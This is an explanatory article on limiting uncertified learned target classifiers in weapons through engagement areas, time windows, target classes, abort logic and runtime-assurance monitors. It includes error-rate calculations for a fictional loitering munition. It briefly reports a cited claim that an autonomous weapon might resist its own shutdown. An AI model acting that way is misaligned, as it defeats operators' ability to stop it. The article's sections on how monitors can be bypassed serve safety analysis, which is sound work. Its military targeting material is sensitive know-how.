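# Containing uncertified target classifiers in weapons: engagement areas, time windows, target classes and abort logic

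## Target classifiers, certification and the four limits

In some weapons, a person chooses the place and the kind of target, and onboard software selects the object to strike after launch. The target classifier is the part of that software that labels what the sensor detects. In a growing number of weapons, engineers use machine learning to train the classifier on a large set of example images instead of writing its rules by hand. They can test such a classifier at length, but they have no settled way to prove that its error rate is low enough for an attack. One proposal is to use the classifier anyway but limit where the weapon may strike, for how long, and against which kinds of object, and specify when it must abort.

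### How a seeker works

A seeker is the sensor and software that steer a weapon to its target. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes any autonomous machine as a loop of sensing, processing and acting. In a weapon, a camera, radar or heat sensor collects a signal from the scene, the software labels the objects in it and selects one, and the weapon fires at that object or flies into it. The person who launched the weapon knows the general kind of target but not which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

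Older seekers label objects using rules or templates written by engineers. A typical air-defence system fires if an incoming object is moving within a certain range of speeds and on a certain trajectory, and some drones that attack radars compare each radio signal they receive with a signature stored before launch. A learned classifier has no such written rule. Its developers feed it labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels. Then they run it on new images. The rule it applies is spread across the parameters, often millions of them, and nobody can read it directly. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses software trained on more than 800,000 image frames. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that these would make less than ten hours of film.

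### Two kinds of error

A classifier can miss a real target, for example by labeling a tank as a boulder, and the weapon flies past. It can also label a tractor as a tank, and the weapon may then make a wrong-target attack, which is an attack on a kind of object the operator did not mean to hit. The misidentification rate is the chance that the classifier labels a given non-target as a target.

Most classifiers attach a score to each label, and engineers choose how high the score must be before the weapon may attack. Raising this threshold prevents some wrong-target attacks but causes more misses. The two errors also harm different people, since a miss hurts the side that launched the weapon, while the victims of a wrong-target attack may have no part in the fighting.

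Published accuracy figures often combine two errors, missing a target and labelling a non-target as one. Suppose a test set holds 900 tanks and 100 tractors. Software that labels everything a tank scores 90 per cent but misidentifies every tractor. Researchers separate the errors with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true kind of object and a column for each label. The misidentification rate is the share of objects in the non-target rows that fall in a target column. Without the rows for tractors, buses and ambulances, buyers can learn little from a high overall accuracy figure about a weapon's risk of attacking the wrong target.

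### What certification asks for

Certification is formal acceptance, based on evidence, that a component meets a stated standard. Here, an uncertified classifier is one that has undergone some testing, but that nobody has shown to meet the standard its role would normally require.

Much of the evidence for a rule-based seeker can come from checking its rules. Engineers read the code, check it against the requirement and test on either side of each boundary, for example with an object slightly too slow or slightly off the expected trajectory. But a component can meet its standard while the consequences of using it remain unpredictable. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel mine, which may detonate every time something heavy enough presses on it, although the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step there.

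A learned classifier does not even have a written rule. Testers can only feed it inputs and record the outputs, and they cannot try every input or work out what fraction of the possible outputs they have covered. Their tests produce a statistical estimate that holds for conditions like those of the test.

Outside those conditions, performance can fall sharply. The *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) benchmark consists of radar images of forty types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone in several kinds of terrain. When the training and test images came from the same mix of places, the best classifier named the right type 96.4 per cent of the time. When the same classifier was trained only on images from sandy, stony ground and bare soil, then tested in a city, a factory and woodland, its accuracy fell to 19.5 per cent. No other model did better than 33.6 per cent. In the woodland alone, the same classifier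 scored 2.7 per cent, about the same as guessing.

The second experiment also used far fewer training images, which probably accounts for part of the fall. Telling forty civilian vehicles apart is also harder than telling a tank from a car, and a weapon does not need to distinguish two makes of van. So the benchmark does not measure any weapon's misidentification rate, but it does show that a score from one kind of terrain can be nearly worthless for predicting performance in another.

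Military images show a similar gap. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of object-detection software, all trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 new frames of people and vehicles, including tanks, from military sites in France and Norway. The best model reached an average precision of 29.3, on a scale from 0 to 100 that falls when software misses objects or reports objects that are not there. Some of the loss was harmless, because the software occasionally left the gun barrel out of the box it drew around a tank, which lowered the score. The study also put every vehicle into one class, so it cannot show how often a model mistakes a car for a tank. It concludes that training on images from the intended setting remains crucial. Purpose-built military software would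 presumably do better, but its accuracy would again be in doubt once the fighting moved somewhere its training images do not cover.

A classifier can fail on new data because it has learned a spurious correlation, some feature that happened to accompany targets in its training images. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2026) describes this problem for sonar. Most radar research relies on MSTAR, a set of images from the 1990s that shows vehicles on flat grass, where the background itself carries clues to the label. Classifiers now score nearly 99 per cent on its basic test. Larger networks often cope better with new data, according to the sonar paper, but a better average doesn't prove that a classifier will work in a particular valley in winter. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, reports that researchers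 have yet to verify systematically how detection software holds up in bad weather or when something partly hides the target.

War adds two difficulties. Conditions drift from the training data as a conflict goes on, for instance when an army changes its uniforms or equipment, and the enemy has every reason to speed this up. Researchers have used a few small stickers to make the image software in self-driving cars read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and an army under attack would work harder at deception than they did.

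Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that certification still follows the pattern used for conventional systems, with little clarity on what to measure in a machine-learning system or what result would be good enough. They also describe how testing can mislead. Developers might train a system on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it slightly after each trial. The adjustments fit the software to the test site, and its performance can drop in other places where it worked well after its original training.

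### The four limits

A fictional weapon makes the proposal concrete. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, destroying itself in the process. An operator sends it to find armoured vehicles inside an area drawn on a map. Its camera feeds a learned classifier, which stopped learning before the weapon entered service. Nobody approves the individual strike, perhaps because jamming has cut the radio link. Four limits apply to it:

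- The engagement area is the bounded space in which the weapon may attack. The operator draws a line around a stretch of road, and the munition may dive only on vehicles inside the line.
- The time window is the period after launch or activation during which the weapon may attack. The operator allows attacks until noon, and a munition that has found nothing by then may no longer dive.
- The target-class restriction is a rule that lets the weapon attack only objects of listed kinds. The list contains tanks and tracked troop carriers. It leaves out trucks, because civilians drive trucks too.
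- Abort logic is the set of rules that make the weapon break off an attack and govern what it does next. If the camera loses the vehicle during the dive, the munition pulls up and heads for an empty field.

The proposal is to accept the classifier and limit its effects. US, UN and Red Cross texts all call for limits of roughly this kind. The approach resembles runtime assurance in safety engineering, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted component during operation and switches to a safe fallback.

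Boulanin, Davison and colleagues found in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) that the users of every autonomous weapon then in service already determined where, when and for how long it could operate, and against which types of target. Some of those weapons also shut down, cancelled the mission or destroyed themselves if they left the conditions their programmers had allowed for. Boulanin and colleagues expect such measures to "reduce or at least compensate for" the weapons' unpredictability.

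That record supports the proposal only in part. The older limits were mostly applied to simple seekers whose rules an engineer could read, and many of the weapons were guns or missile launchers fixed in place and supervised by people. The fictional munition moves, searches for targets and has a classifier nobody can inspect. Its limits have to make up for missing evidence about the seeker as well as uncertainty about the battlefield, and decades of air defence at sea provide little evidence about whether they can.

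### Three ways a limit can help

Limits do different kinds of work, and discussions of them often run the kinds together. If the munition dives on whatever its classifier labels a target, and misidentifications are rare, the harm to expect from wrong-target attacks is roughly a product of three numbers:

expected harm ≈ N × m × h

N is the number of non-targets the classifier examines, m is the misidentification rate, and h is the average harm of one wrong-target attack. A limit can affect any of the three.

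It can make the classifier right more often, which lowers m. An operator who sends the munition only over open ground in daylight, in conditions that match its training images, improves the classifier's accuracy without changing the software. In the radar benchmark, accuracy was 96.4 per cent on familiar terrain and 19.5 per cent on unfamiliar terrain.

An earlier deadline can lower N by giving the classifier fewer chances to be wrong, since fewer tractors pass under the camera. The classifier is still just as likely to mistake any one of them for a tank.

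It can also make the errors less harmful, which lowers h. If the residents have left the area, a weapon that mistakenly dives on a parked tractor destroys the tractor but kills no one. A smaller warhead reduces the harm too, but neither measure prevents errors.

Each claim needs different evidence. To show that a limit lowers N, a planner needs a count of the vehicles likely to pass through the area, which reconnaissance can supply. To show that it lowers h, the planner needs to know who is there. To show that it lowers m, the planner needs test results for the classifier under the conditions of the attack, and the classifier is uncertified because such results are scarce. So a reduction in m, the most attractive kind of help, is also the hardest to establish without doing part of the work of certification.

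Lowering one of the three numbers can also raise another. A small engagement area over a market town may contain more civilian vehicles than a large one over desert, and an operator who moves the area to avoid the town may send the munition over woodland that the classifier's training images did not include.

External limits are a disputed way to manage a weapon with an unproven classifier. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that regulators should control the classification algorithm rather than the weapon's outcomes, because testing cannot reveal everything an opaque system may do. Some of the failures they list, such as a weapon resisting its own shutdown, rest on hypothetical scenarios and have little to do with a classifier that only labels images. Drift, which they also raise, is an ordinary problem, and limiting the engagement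 area does not prevent it.

Whether their objection defeats the proposal depends on how the weapon enforces each limit. A boundary that the munition enforces from its own position holds whatever label the classifier produces. But if objects are checked against the list of permitted targets only by the classifier's own label, a tractor mislabelled as a tank counts as a permitted target and the munition attacks it.

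## How a simple monitor can stand in for an uncertified component

Safety engineers had to contain components they could not certify long before weapons used learned classifiers. They often need a component that is too complex to prove correct, so they pair it with a monitor, a simpler component that can veto its actions. Under certain conditions, most of the safety proof can then rest on the monitor.

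### The argument for containment

The case for containing a component instead of certifying it has six steps:

1. The event that the designers fear is one that a monitor can detect early enough to prevent.
2. The monitor does not depend on the component, and engineers have proved that the monitor itself works.
3. The component has no way to act except through the monitor.
4. Whenever the monitor blocks an action, the system has something safe to do instead.
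5. The feared event can therefore happen only if the monitor or the fallback fails, however badly the component behaves.
6. So engineers can certify the monitor and the fallback and leave the component uncertified.

Steps 1 to 4 are the four conditions: detectability, independence, no bypass and safe fallback.

Detectability means that the monitor can measure the feared event, or something that reliably comes before it, in time to act. If the feared event is a dive outside the engagement area, the monitor can use simple arithmetic to compare the munition's position, taken from its navigation system, with the boundary on the operator's map. A munition that moves at 60 metres per second and needs four seconds to break off covers 240 metres after the veto, so the monitor has to act at least that far inside the boundary.

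A monitor can also meet its specification and still fail because it checks for the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an example from American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The Airbus had a monitor to detect faults in a data bus, which carries readings between the aircraft's systems. Its designers had judged that no airliner could roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so the monitor treated any faster reading as a bus fault. The aircraft stalled and did roll that fast. The monitor reset the bus as specified, and the cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were fighting to recover.

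An independent monitor must not fail for the same reasons as the component it checks, and engineers need separate evidence that it is sound. Littlewood and Rushby give an example in which the first requirement was not met. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise an alarm. However, the aircraft's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed, so the alarm depended on the computers it was meant to check. The fuel computer in charge had a fault that the system did not count as a failure, so the warning computer ignored the alarm.

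*TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends monitors for self-driving cars as a way to reduce the trust that a learned component needs. It also advises engineers not to assume that two components fail independently, and to look for correlated failures in experimental data where they can. A monitor that examines the same camera image as the munition's classifier could well fail at the same time, since smoke or glare could mislead both.

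No bypass means that every command from the component passes through the monitor before it reaches the controls. Engineers can check this by tracing the wiring and the software. An override switch that lets an operator quickly turn off the boundary is a bypass, and so is a second connection left in place after testing.

A safe fallback is easiest to find for a machine that can stop. A nuclear reactor can drop its control rods and shut down. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to be another way of flying. A munition in flight might climb, circle or head for an empty field. The fallback also has to be tolerable when the monitor raises a false alarm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a false alarm blanked the cockpit displays while the crew was trying to recover from a stall.

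The conclusion in step 6 covers only the event in step 1. Certifying a component means collecting evidence about everything it is supposed to do, while a monitor on the munition's position provides evidence only about position. A designer who is worried about several events has to repeat the argument for each one.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software on a running machine without endangering it. The machine has a new controller that performs well but may contain faults, and a simple one that engineers have verified. The engineers calculate the set of situations from which the simple controller can bring the machine back to safety. A switch lets the new controller run while the machine stays well inside that set, and hands control to the simple one before the machine leaves it.

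Suppose a cart has to balance an upright pole, and the simple controller can rescue the pole from any lean of up to 15 degrees. The switch might then hand control to it at 10 degrees, which leaves room for delay and measurement error. Below that angle, the new controller can behave in any way, even one its designers didn't foresee. The engineers have to prove the simple controller, the switch and the 15-degree figure, but not the new controller.

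Runtime assurance is the broader family of designs that grew out of this one. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain that the monitors, switch and fallback must meet a higher level of assurance than the function they guard. ASTM International, a standards body, issued a standard practice for such designs in aircraft in 2021. The same basic structure appears in recent work on much larger learned models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out a research agenda for robots, cars and drones that use these models. Its bottom layer is a Simplex arrangement with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller that can take over.

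Engineers mainly have to choose what the monitor should watch, and Fenn and colleagues find a difficulty with each option. A monitor on the inputs could block the munition's classifier whenever the camera image falls outside the conditions the classifier handles well. But someone has to define those conditions completely, and many of the tools that detect unfamiliar images are themselves learned models. Engineers can build a monitor on the outputs without knowing how the classifier works, but they need a rule for which outputs are safe.

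The monitor could instead have its own sensor, such as one that measures visibility and blocks attacks in fog. This protects against causes of failure that engineers already know about. Fenn and colleagues also report an objection from the designers of a rival architecture, who expect the main system's perception to be better resourced and more capable than the monitor's. If so, the monitor would have poorer information than the system it checks, which would be a minor problem if it only had to measure fog but a serious one if it had to identify a vehicle.

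### How aviation divides the burden of proof

Civil aviation engineers assign each aircraft function a development assurance level from A to E, based on how much harm its failure could do. Level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, requires the most rigorous development and the most evidence. A function that works alone has to meet the full requirement for its task. This is a problem for learned functions, for which Fenn and colleagues found no accepted way to determine failure rates and no agreed way to demonstrate a given level.

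Under aviation industry guidelines, engineers can build a simple monitor to assurance level A and the complex function it watches to the less strict level C. The monitor turns a wrong output into a missing one, which the designers accept because the aircraft can do without the function or has another system to perform it. This arrangement would gain them little if losing the function were as dangerous as getting a wrong answer from it.

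Fenn and colleagues list three requirements that a designer has to meet before taking this credit for a learned function:

- The learned function itself must reach at least level C, and the designer may take the credit only once. If another part of the design has already served as a reason to lower the function's level, the monitor cannot lower it again.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function, in all operating conditions.
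- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think engineers can in principle achieve the last of these by isolating the monitor, but they are unsure whether anyone can meet the other two for a learned function. So established practice supports containment less than it seems to. Level C is a lower standard of proof, but an uncertified classifier may still not meet it. Under the rule against taking credit twice, the designer of a weapon with several limits could not lower the classifier's level once because of the engagement area and again because of a separate monitor on the target's class.

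They warn about shared pre-processing, which is an easy mistake to make. Before a camera image reaches a learned model, ordinary software usually crops it, resizes it and adjusts its brightness. The monitor may need some of the same operations, so a designer may want to do them once and send the result to both. If a fault in the shared software shifts the image by a few hundred pixels, the classifier and the monitor both work from the same wrong picture, and the monitor has no sign of the error.

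The assurance levels also conflict, because a level A monitor that depends on level C pre-processing rests on level C evidence. The designer can raise the shared software to level A, which costs more, or give the monitor the raw signal and a separate, highly assured routine to prepare it. The second option is simple for the munition's boundary, because position comes from the navigation system and never passes through the camera software. A monitor that checks what kind of vehicle lies ahead is harder to separate in this way.

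### Software control categories

American weapons programmes follow a different standard based on a similar idea. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Defense Department's system-safety standard, requires engineers to place software in one of five categories according to how much control it has over a hazard. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this use of control categories as unique to the standard and explain that software with more autonomy over a hazardous function takes more effort to assure. The table lists the work required when the hazard could kill someone.

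| Control category | The software's power over the hazard | Work required if the hazard could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | It acts, and nothing else can detect the problem and intervene | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth for safety |
| 2, semi-autonomous | It acts, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and intervene | The same as category 1 |
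| 3, redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that another control entity must complete, with independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth for safety |
| 4, influential | It supplies information that an operator uses | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth for safety |
| 5, no safety impact | It has no power over the hazard | None specific to safety |

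For hazards that could kill, categories 1 and 2 require the same work, so an independent mechanism with time to intervene does not reduce it by itself. The work first decreases at category 3, where the software cannot complete the action alone. For hazards that could cause severe injury but not death, category 2 already reduces the work somewhat. Category 3 removes the analysis of the code, which is the step engineers are least able to perform on a learned classifier because it has no written rule to read.

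A weapons designer therefore has a strong reason to want category 3. Whether the fictional munition would qualify depends on the hazard. If the hazard is a dive outside the engagement area, a separate boundary check sits between the classifier and the controls, so the designer can argue that the classifier alone cannot cause it. If the hazard is a dive on a tractor inside the area, no other mechanism can detect the error, so the classifier falls in category 1 regardless of the weapon's other safeguards.

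### What a monitor is worth in numbers

Assurance levels and control categories set how much work engineers must do, but they don't measure how safe the result is. Littlewood and Rushby give a way to calculate that. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so the regulators required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 times it was needed. The other is hard-wired and so simple that an engineer might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

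They describe the complex system by its chance of failing on a given occasion, p<sub>A</sub>, and the simple one by the chance that its design contains any relevant fault, p<sub>B</sub>. They then prove that

chance that the whole system fails on a given occasion ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

The proof starts from the fact that a simple part with no fault never fails, which keeps the whole system safe on every occasion. So the whole system can fail only if the complex part fails on this occasion and the simple part is faulty. The first condition concerns one occasion and the second is permanent, so learning that the simple part is faulty doesn't help an engineer predict whether the complex part will fail today. Once the chance of each is known, the chance of both is therefore their product. Littlewood and Rushby also assume the worst about a faulty simple part, that it fails every time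 the complex part does.

The result also applies to monitors that watch an operating component, with a failure rate in place of the chance of failure per occasion. If a component fails 1 time in 100 and its monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the hazard gets through at most 1 time in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

A monitor with a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed is different from one that misses 1 failure in 100. If two components both fail occasionally, engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates, because some situations are harder for both. A vehicle half hidden under a net, for example, may defeat both the classifier and a second classifier meant to check it. The joint failure rate will then usually be higher than the product, by an amount that is difficult to estimate. Engineers can multiply the classifier's failure rate by the monitor's chance of being flawed only if the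 monitor is simple enough that they can seriously claim it has no faults at all, which rules out a second learned classifier.

The average of 1 in 10,000 also does not show how the failures would be distributed. Every munition of a given type carries the same monitor design, so any flaw in that design would affect the whole stockpile. Across 1,000 flights the expected number of failures is at most 0.1, but that figure combines a 99 per cent chance of none with a 1 per cent chance of about ten.

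Shared causes of failure can add far more to the bound than the product does. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for failures that would affect both parts at once, such as a broken sensor that both rely on or a misunderstanding in the requirements, and the bound becomes roughly C + p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>. With their example values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for the complex part and 1 in 100 for the simple one, the bound is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If the munition's navigation and its monitor had a shared cause of failure of 1 in 1,000, the bound in the earlier example would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000, and further improvement to the classifier or the monitor would hardly lower it.

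The bound also depends on p<sub>A</sub>, the failure rate, which is uncertain for an uncertified classifier. If the true failure rate in unfamiliar terrain were 1 in 10, the bound would be 1 in 1,000. If the classifier failed every time, the bound would be 1 in 100, which is the chance that the monitor is flawed.

Finally, the bound covers only the hazard that the monitor guards against. As Littlewood and Rushby write, "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". If the monitor checks position, the 1 in 10,000 bound applies to dives outside the engagement area. A classifier that mislabels 1 tractor in 100 will still do so inside the area.

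### When the component can be anything

A formula that needs the classifier's failure rate is hard to use when nobody has a trustworthy estimate of it. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026, Wan, Xie and colleagues work out when a guarantee can hold without that rate. They study any component that proposes actions, such as a learned controller or a language model that writes plans. A gate between the component and the machine carries out the proposals it permits and switches to a certified fallback for the rest.

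In their design the gate draws up a list of permitted actions, and the machine carries out a proposal only if it is on the list. They prove that, for the worst possible component, the chance of an unsafe proposal getting through is exactly the chance that the list contains at least one unsafe action, because that component would choose an unsafe action whenever one was permitted. The gate therefore has to ensure that every action on the list is safe. Checking proposals one by one is a weaker safeguard, especially when the component can try again after a refusal.

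Over a whole mission, the chance of breaking the safety rule is at most

Γ + Σε + η

Γ (gamma) is the chance that the gate's estimate of the machine's situation is wrong at any point. Each ε (epsilon) is the chance that the gate calculates its list incorrectly at one step, and Σ adds these chances over all the steps. The ε terms are zero if the gate calculates its list without randomness. η (eta) is the risk that remains after the proof that engineers completed before deployment, including their proof of the fallback.

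The component does not appear in the formula, so the bound would stay the same even if engineers retrained or replaced the component, or an enemy wrote it, in the middle of a mission. A poor component makes the machine less useful, because the gate blocks more of the component's proposals and the fallback takes over more often.

Suppose the munition's navigation error has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the safety margin at some point in the flight, and the proof of the veto and the escape route leaves another 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. The chance of an attack outside the area is then at most 2 in 10,000, whichever classifier is used. Littlewood and Rushby's bound can give a better figure when the component is known to be good, but the theorem of Wan and colleagues is more useful for an uncertified classifier because its figure holds even when the component is bad.

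The theorem requires that there be no bypass. Wan and colleagues take this to mean that the gate's list must not depend on unverified information from the component, unless that information can only shorten the list. Their example of a bypass is a gate that waives its check when the component reports high confidence, because a component that always reported high confidence would never be checked. The equivalent in a weapon would be a rule that skips a second check on the target whenever the classifier's score is above 99 per cent. This rule would skip the check even when the classifier is confidently wrong, though it might seem a sensible way to save time.

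Wan and colleagues show that the original Simplex guarantee is a special case of their own, in which the gate observes the machine's true situation directly. When the gate has to estimate the situation, the guarantee can be no better than the estimate. They also prove a limit on any gate whose sensors cannot tell two situations apart, which bears on when a weapon should abort. The paper is a recent draft, but its central proof is only a few lines long, so other researchers can check it easily.

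### Two cases from flight testing

The best-known monitor of this kind in military aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters, watches a human pilot. Fenn and colleagues call the evidence that runtime assurance works in aviation compelling, and they cite Auto GCAS. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness under heavy acceleration or lost track of which way is up. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent and only an immediate manoeuvre can prevent it, the system takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

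The design meets all four conditions, so nobody needs to certify that the pilot will never faint. The aircraft can measure its height, speed and direction, and the ground does not move. The calculation does not depend on whether the pilot is awake. The system can override the stick, and a climb is nearly always safe.

Learned software has flown an aircraft under a similar arrangement. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Learned software first flew it in December 2022, and in 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reported in 2024 that the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Few certification processes could keep up with changes at that rate. The aircraft's own systems could disengage the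 experimental software, and so could the human safety pilots on board. According to DARPA, the pilots did not need to during the dogfights.

These flights support the containment argument for the hazards of flying: hitting the ground, overstressing the airframe or getting too close to another aircraft. They are weaker evidence for a monitor that works alone, because a trained pilot was in the cockpit as an additional fallback. They provide no evidence about choosing targets, because the opponent in each dogfight was already known.

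### What a weapon's monitor cannot measure

An aircraft can measure its height in several ways, such as by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation. These instruments work on different principles, so they can check one another. Whether the object below is a tank also has a definite answer, but a weapon has to infer it from appearance. Whether the tank is a lawful target is harder still to determine, because no instrument measures it and the answer can depend on things that no image shows reliably, such as whether the crew is surrendering or civilians are sheltering behind the tank.

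The detectability problem also makes it hard to keep the monitor independent of the classifier. To catch a tractor that the classifier has labelled as a tank, a monitor needs its own way to tell tractors from tanks. If it uses a learned model, engineers face the same problem of proof as they did with the classifier. If a simple rule works, the weapon's designers have to explain why they needed the learned classifier. Fenn and colleagues identify this circularity in a different design, in which software replaces a learned estimate with a safe value when the situation looks risky. Recognising a risky situation is usually a perception problem too, so the safeguard itself depends on trustworthy perception.

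A simple monitor could block some of the classifier's errors because it only has to rule out some of the things that are not tanks, which is easier than recognising tanks. A vehicle two metres long is not a tank, and neither is one moving at 150 kilometres an hour. A second sensor could apply such rules without a learned model. But each rule catches only the errors it describes, and a tractor about as long as a small armoured vehicle and moving at the same speed would pass these length and speed rules. In the terms of step 1, the monitor detects "too short" or "too fast", while the designers fear "wrong target". The monitor on Flight 903 had the same kind of gap between what it measured and what it was meant to detect.

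A weapon can measure its own position, the time since launch, its speed and the state of its radio link about as well as an aircraft can. Containment can therefore give strong assurance that the weapon will not attack outside its area or after its deadline, but it does not correct the classifier's labels inside those limits.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a monitor for the harder question in the late 2000s and called it an ethical governor, after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan place the governor between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. The governor checks each proposed attack against written constraints that its designers derived from the laws of war and the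 rules of engagement. An attack can proceed only if at least one constraint requires it and none forbids it. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and searches for a combination of weapon and firing position that keeps this harm in proportion to the target's military value. If it finds none, the weapon does not fire.

In principle, the governor satisfies two of the four conditions well. All lethal commands pass through it, and holding fire is usually safe for a robot, which does not need to shoot first to protect its own life. Engineers can also inspect its written constraints one at a time, which they cannot do with a learned classifier. The difficulty is getting reliable facts to apply those constraints to. One simulated test recreated a 2006 incident in which American forces held their fire on a gathering of Taliban fighters at a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because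 the group was too close to a protected site. A cemetery has a fixed position on a map, so this constraint works like the boundary around the munition. But the governor relied on the robot's own perception to determine whether the people there were fighters, and it had no independent way to check.

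## How much the limits reduce wrong-target attacks

The classifier will still make mistakes inside the engagement area, but a planner can give it fewer chances to make them by choosing a smaller area and a shorter time window. A short calculation shows the size of the reduction.

### Counting the chances

Some civilian vehicles are already in the area when the window opens. If there are η (eta) of them per square kilometre and the area covers A square kilometres, the munition finds ηA on average. Others drive in later. If λ (lambda) vehicles arrive each minute and the window lasts T minutes, they add λT. The average number of civilian vehicles that pass under the camera is

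N = ηA + λT

The classifier mistakes each of them for a tank with probability q. This is the misidentification rate, which the earlier formula for expected harm called m. Multiplying the two gives w, the average number of wrong triggers, meaning labels that would send the munition into a dive on a civilian vehicle:

w = q × (ηA + λT)

An average of 0.4 means that most flights bring no wrong trigger, some bring one and a few bring several. To find the chance of none, imagine cutting the flight into a very large number of small pieces, n, each with a chance w/n of a wrong trigger. The chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − w/n)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches e<sup>−w</sup> as the pieces shrink (e is about 2.718). So

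chance of at least one wrong trigger = 1 − e<sup>−w</sup>

The formula assumes that vehicles come and go independently, that the classifier assesses each vehicle once, with the same error rate for all of them, and that the munition's boundary and clock never fail. Convoys and columns of refugees violate the first assumption because their vehicles travel together.

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology used a formula of the same form. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) multiplies the density of objects that could fool a munition by the chance that it attacks one it meets, and calls the product the false target attack rate. The chance of searching an area without a false attack is then e raised to minus that rate times the area, which is the formula above without arrivals. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold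 for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) write the model over flight time, so that the density and the classifier's settings can change along the route.

A munition that keeps sweeping fresh ground searches an area equal to its speed times the width of the camera's strip times the flight time, so the area grows in proportion to flight time. A munition that circles over the same ground soon scans everything parked there. After that, extra flight time adds risk only through new arrivals and repeated looks at the same objects.

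Jacques checked his formulas against a simulation in eight cases, and the results differed by at most 5.5 per cent. That supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether a planner will have the right inputs. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, takes the density of false targets from "readily available battlespace intelligence". Civilian traffic changes by the hour, so a count from yesterday morning may be a poor estimate for this afternoon.

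These papers were mainly about wasted munitions. In one of Jacques's simulated cases, two munitions hunting a single target succeeded 72 per cent of the time. When the false attack rate was ten times higher, they succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, because they had usually already attacked something else. An army therefore has its own reasons to want few false attacks, apart from the danger to the people in the tractors.

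### The munition in numbers

Suppose the fictional munition's area holds two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and its classifier mistakes 2 in 100 of them for tanks. The table shows what happens when the planner changes one thing at a time.

| Area (km²) | Arrivals during the window | q | Civilian vehicles met | w | Chance of a wrong trigger (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 | 33 |
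| 10 | None | 0.002 | 20 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 1 | None | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 a minute for 30 minutes | 0.02 | 17 | 0.34 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.5 a minute for 4 minutes | 0.02 | 4 | 0.08 | 8 |

An area one-tenth the size gives the same 4 per cent as a classifier ten times better. This is the best argument for containment, because the smaller area is much easier to get. A planner can redraw a line on a map in a minute. To show with 95 per cent confidence that q is below 0.02, testers must run the classifier on about 150 civilian vehicles in a row without a mistake. To show that q is below 0.002, they need about 1,500, with vehicles and terrain like those of the attack.

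Vehicles that arrive during the time window undo most of that gain. If one drives in every two minutes, a half-hour window brings the risk for the 1 km² area back to 29 per cent, because 15 of the 17 vehicles arrive after the start. In the formula, the area limit reduces the number of vehicles present at the start and the time window reduces the number that arrive later, so on a busy road a small area achieves little without a short window.

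A smaller area also keeps out parked vehicles better than moving ones. If traffic crosses the boundary evenly on all sides, arrivals are proportional to the boundary's length. A 10 km² square has a 12.6 km boundary and a 1 km² square has a 4 km boundary, so reducing the area tenfold only cuts arrivals to about a third. If both squares straddle the same road and that road carries all the traffic, arrivals don't fall.

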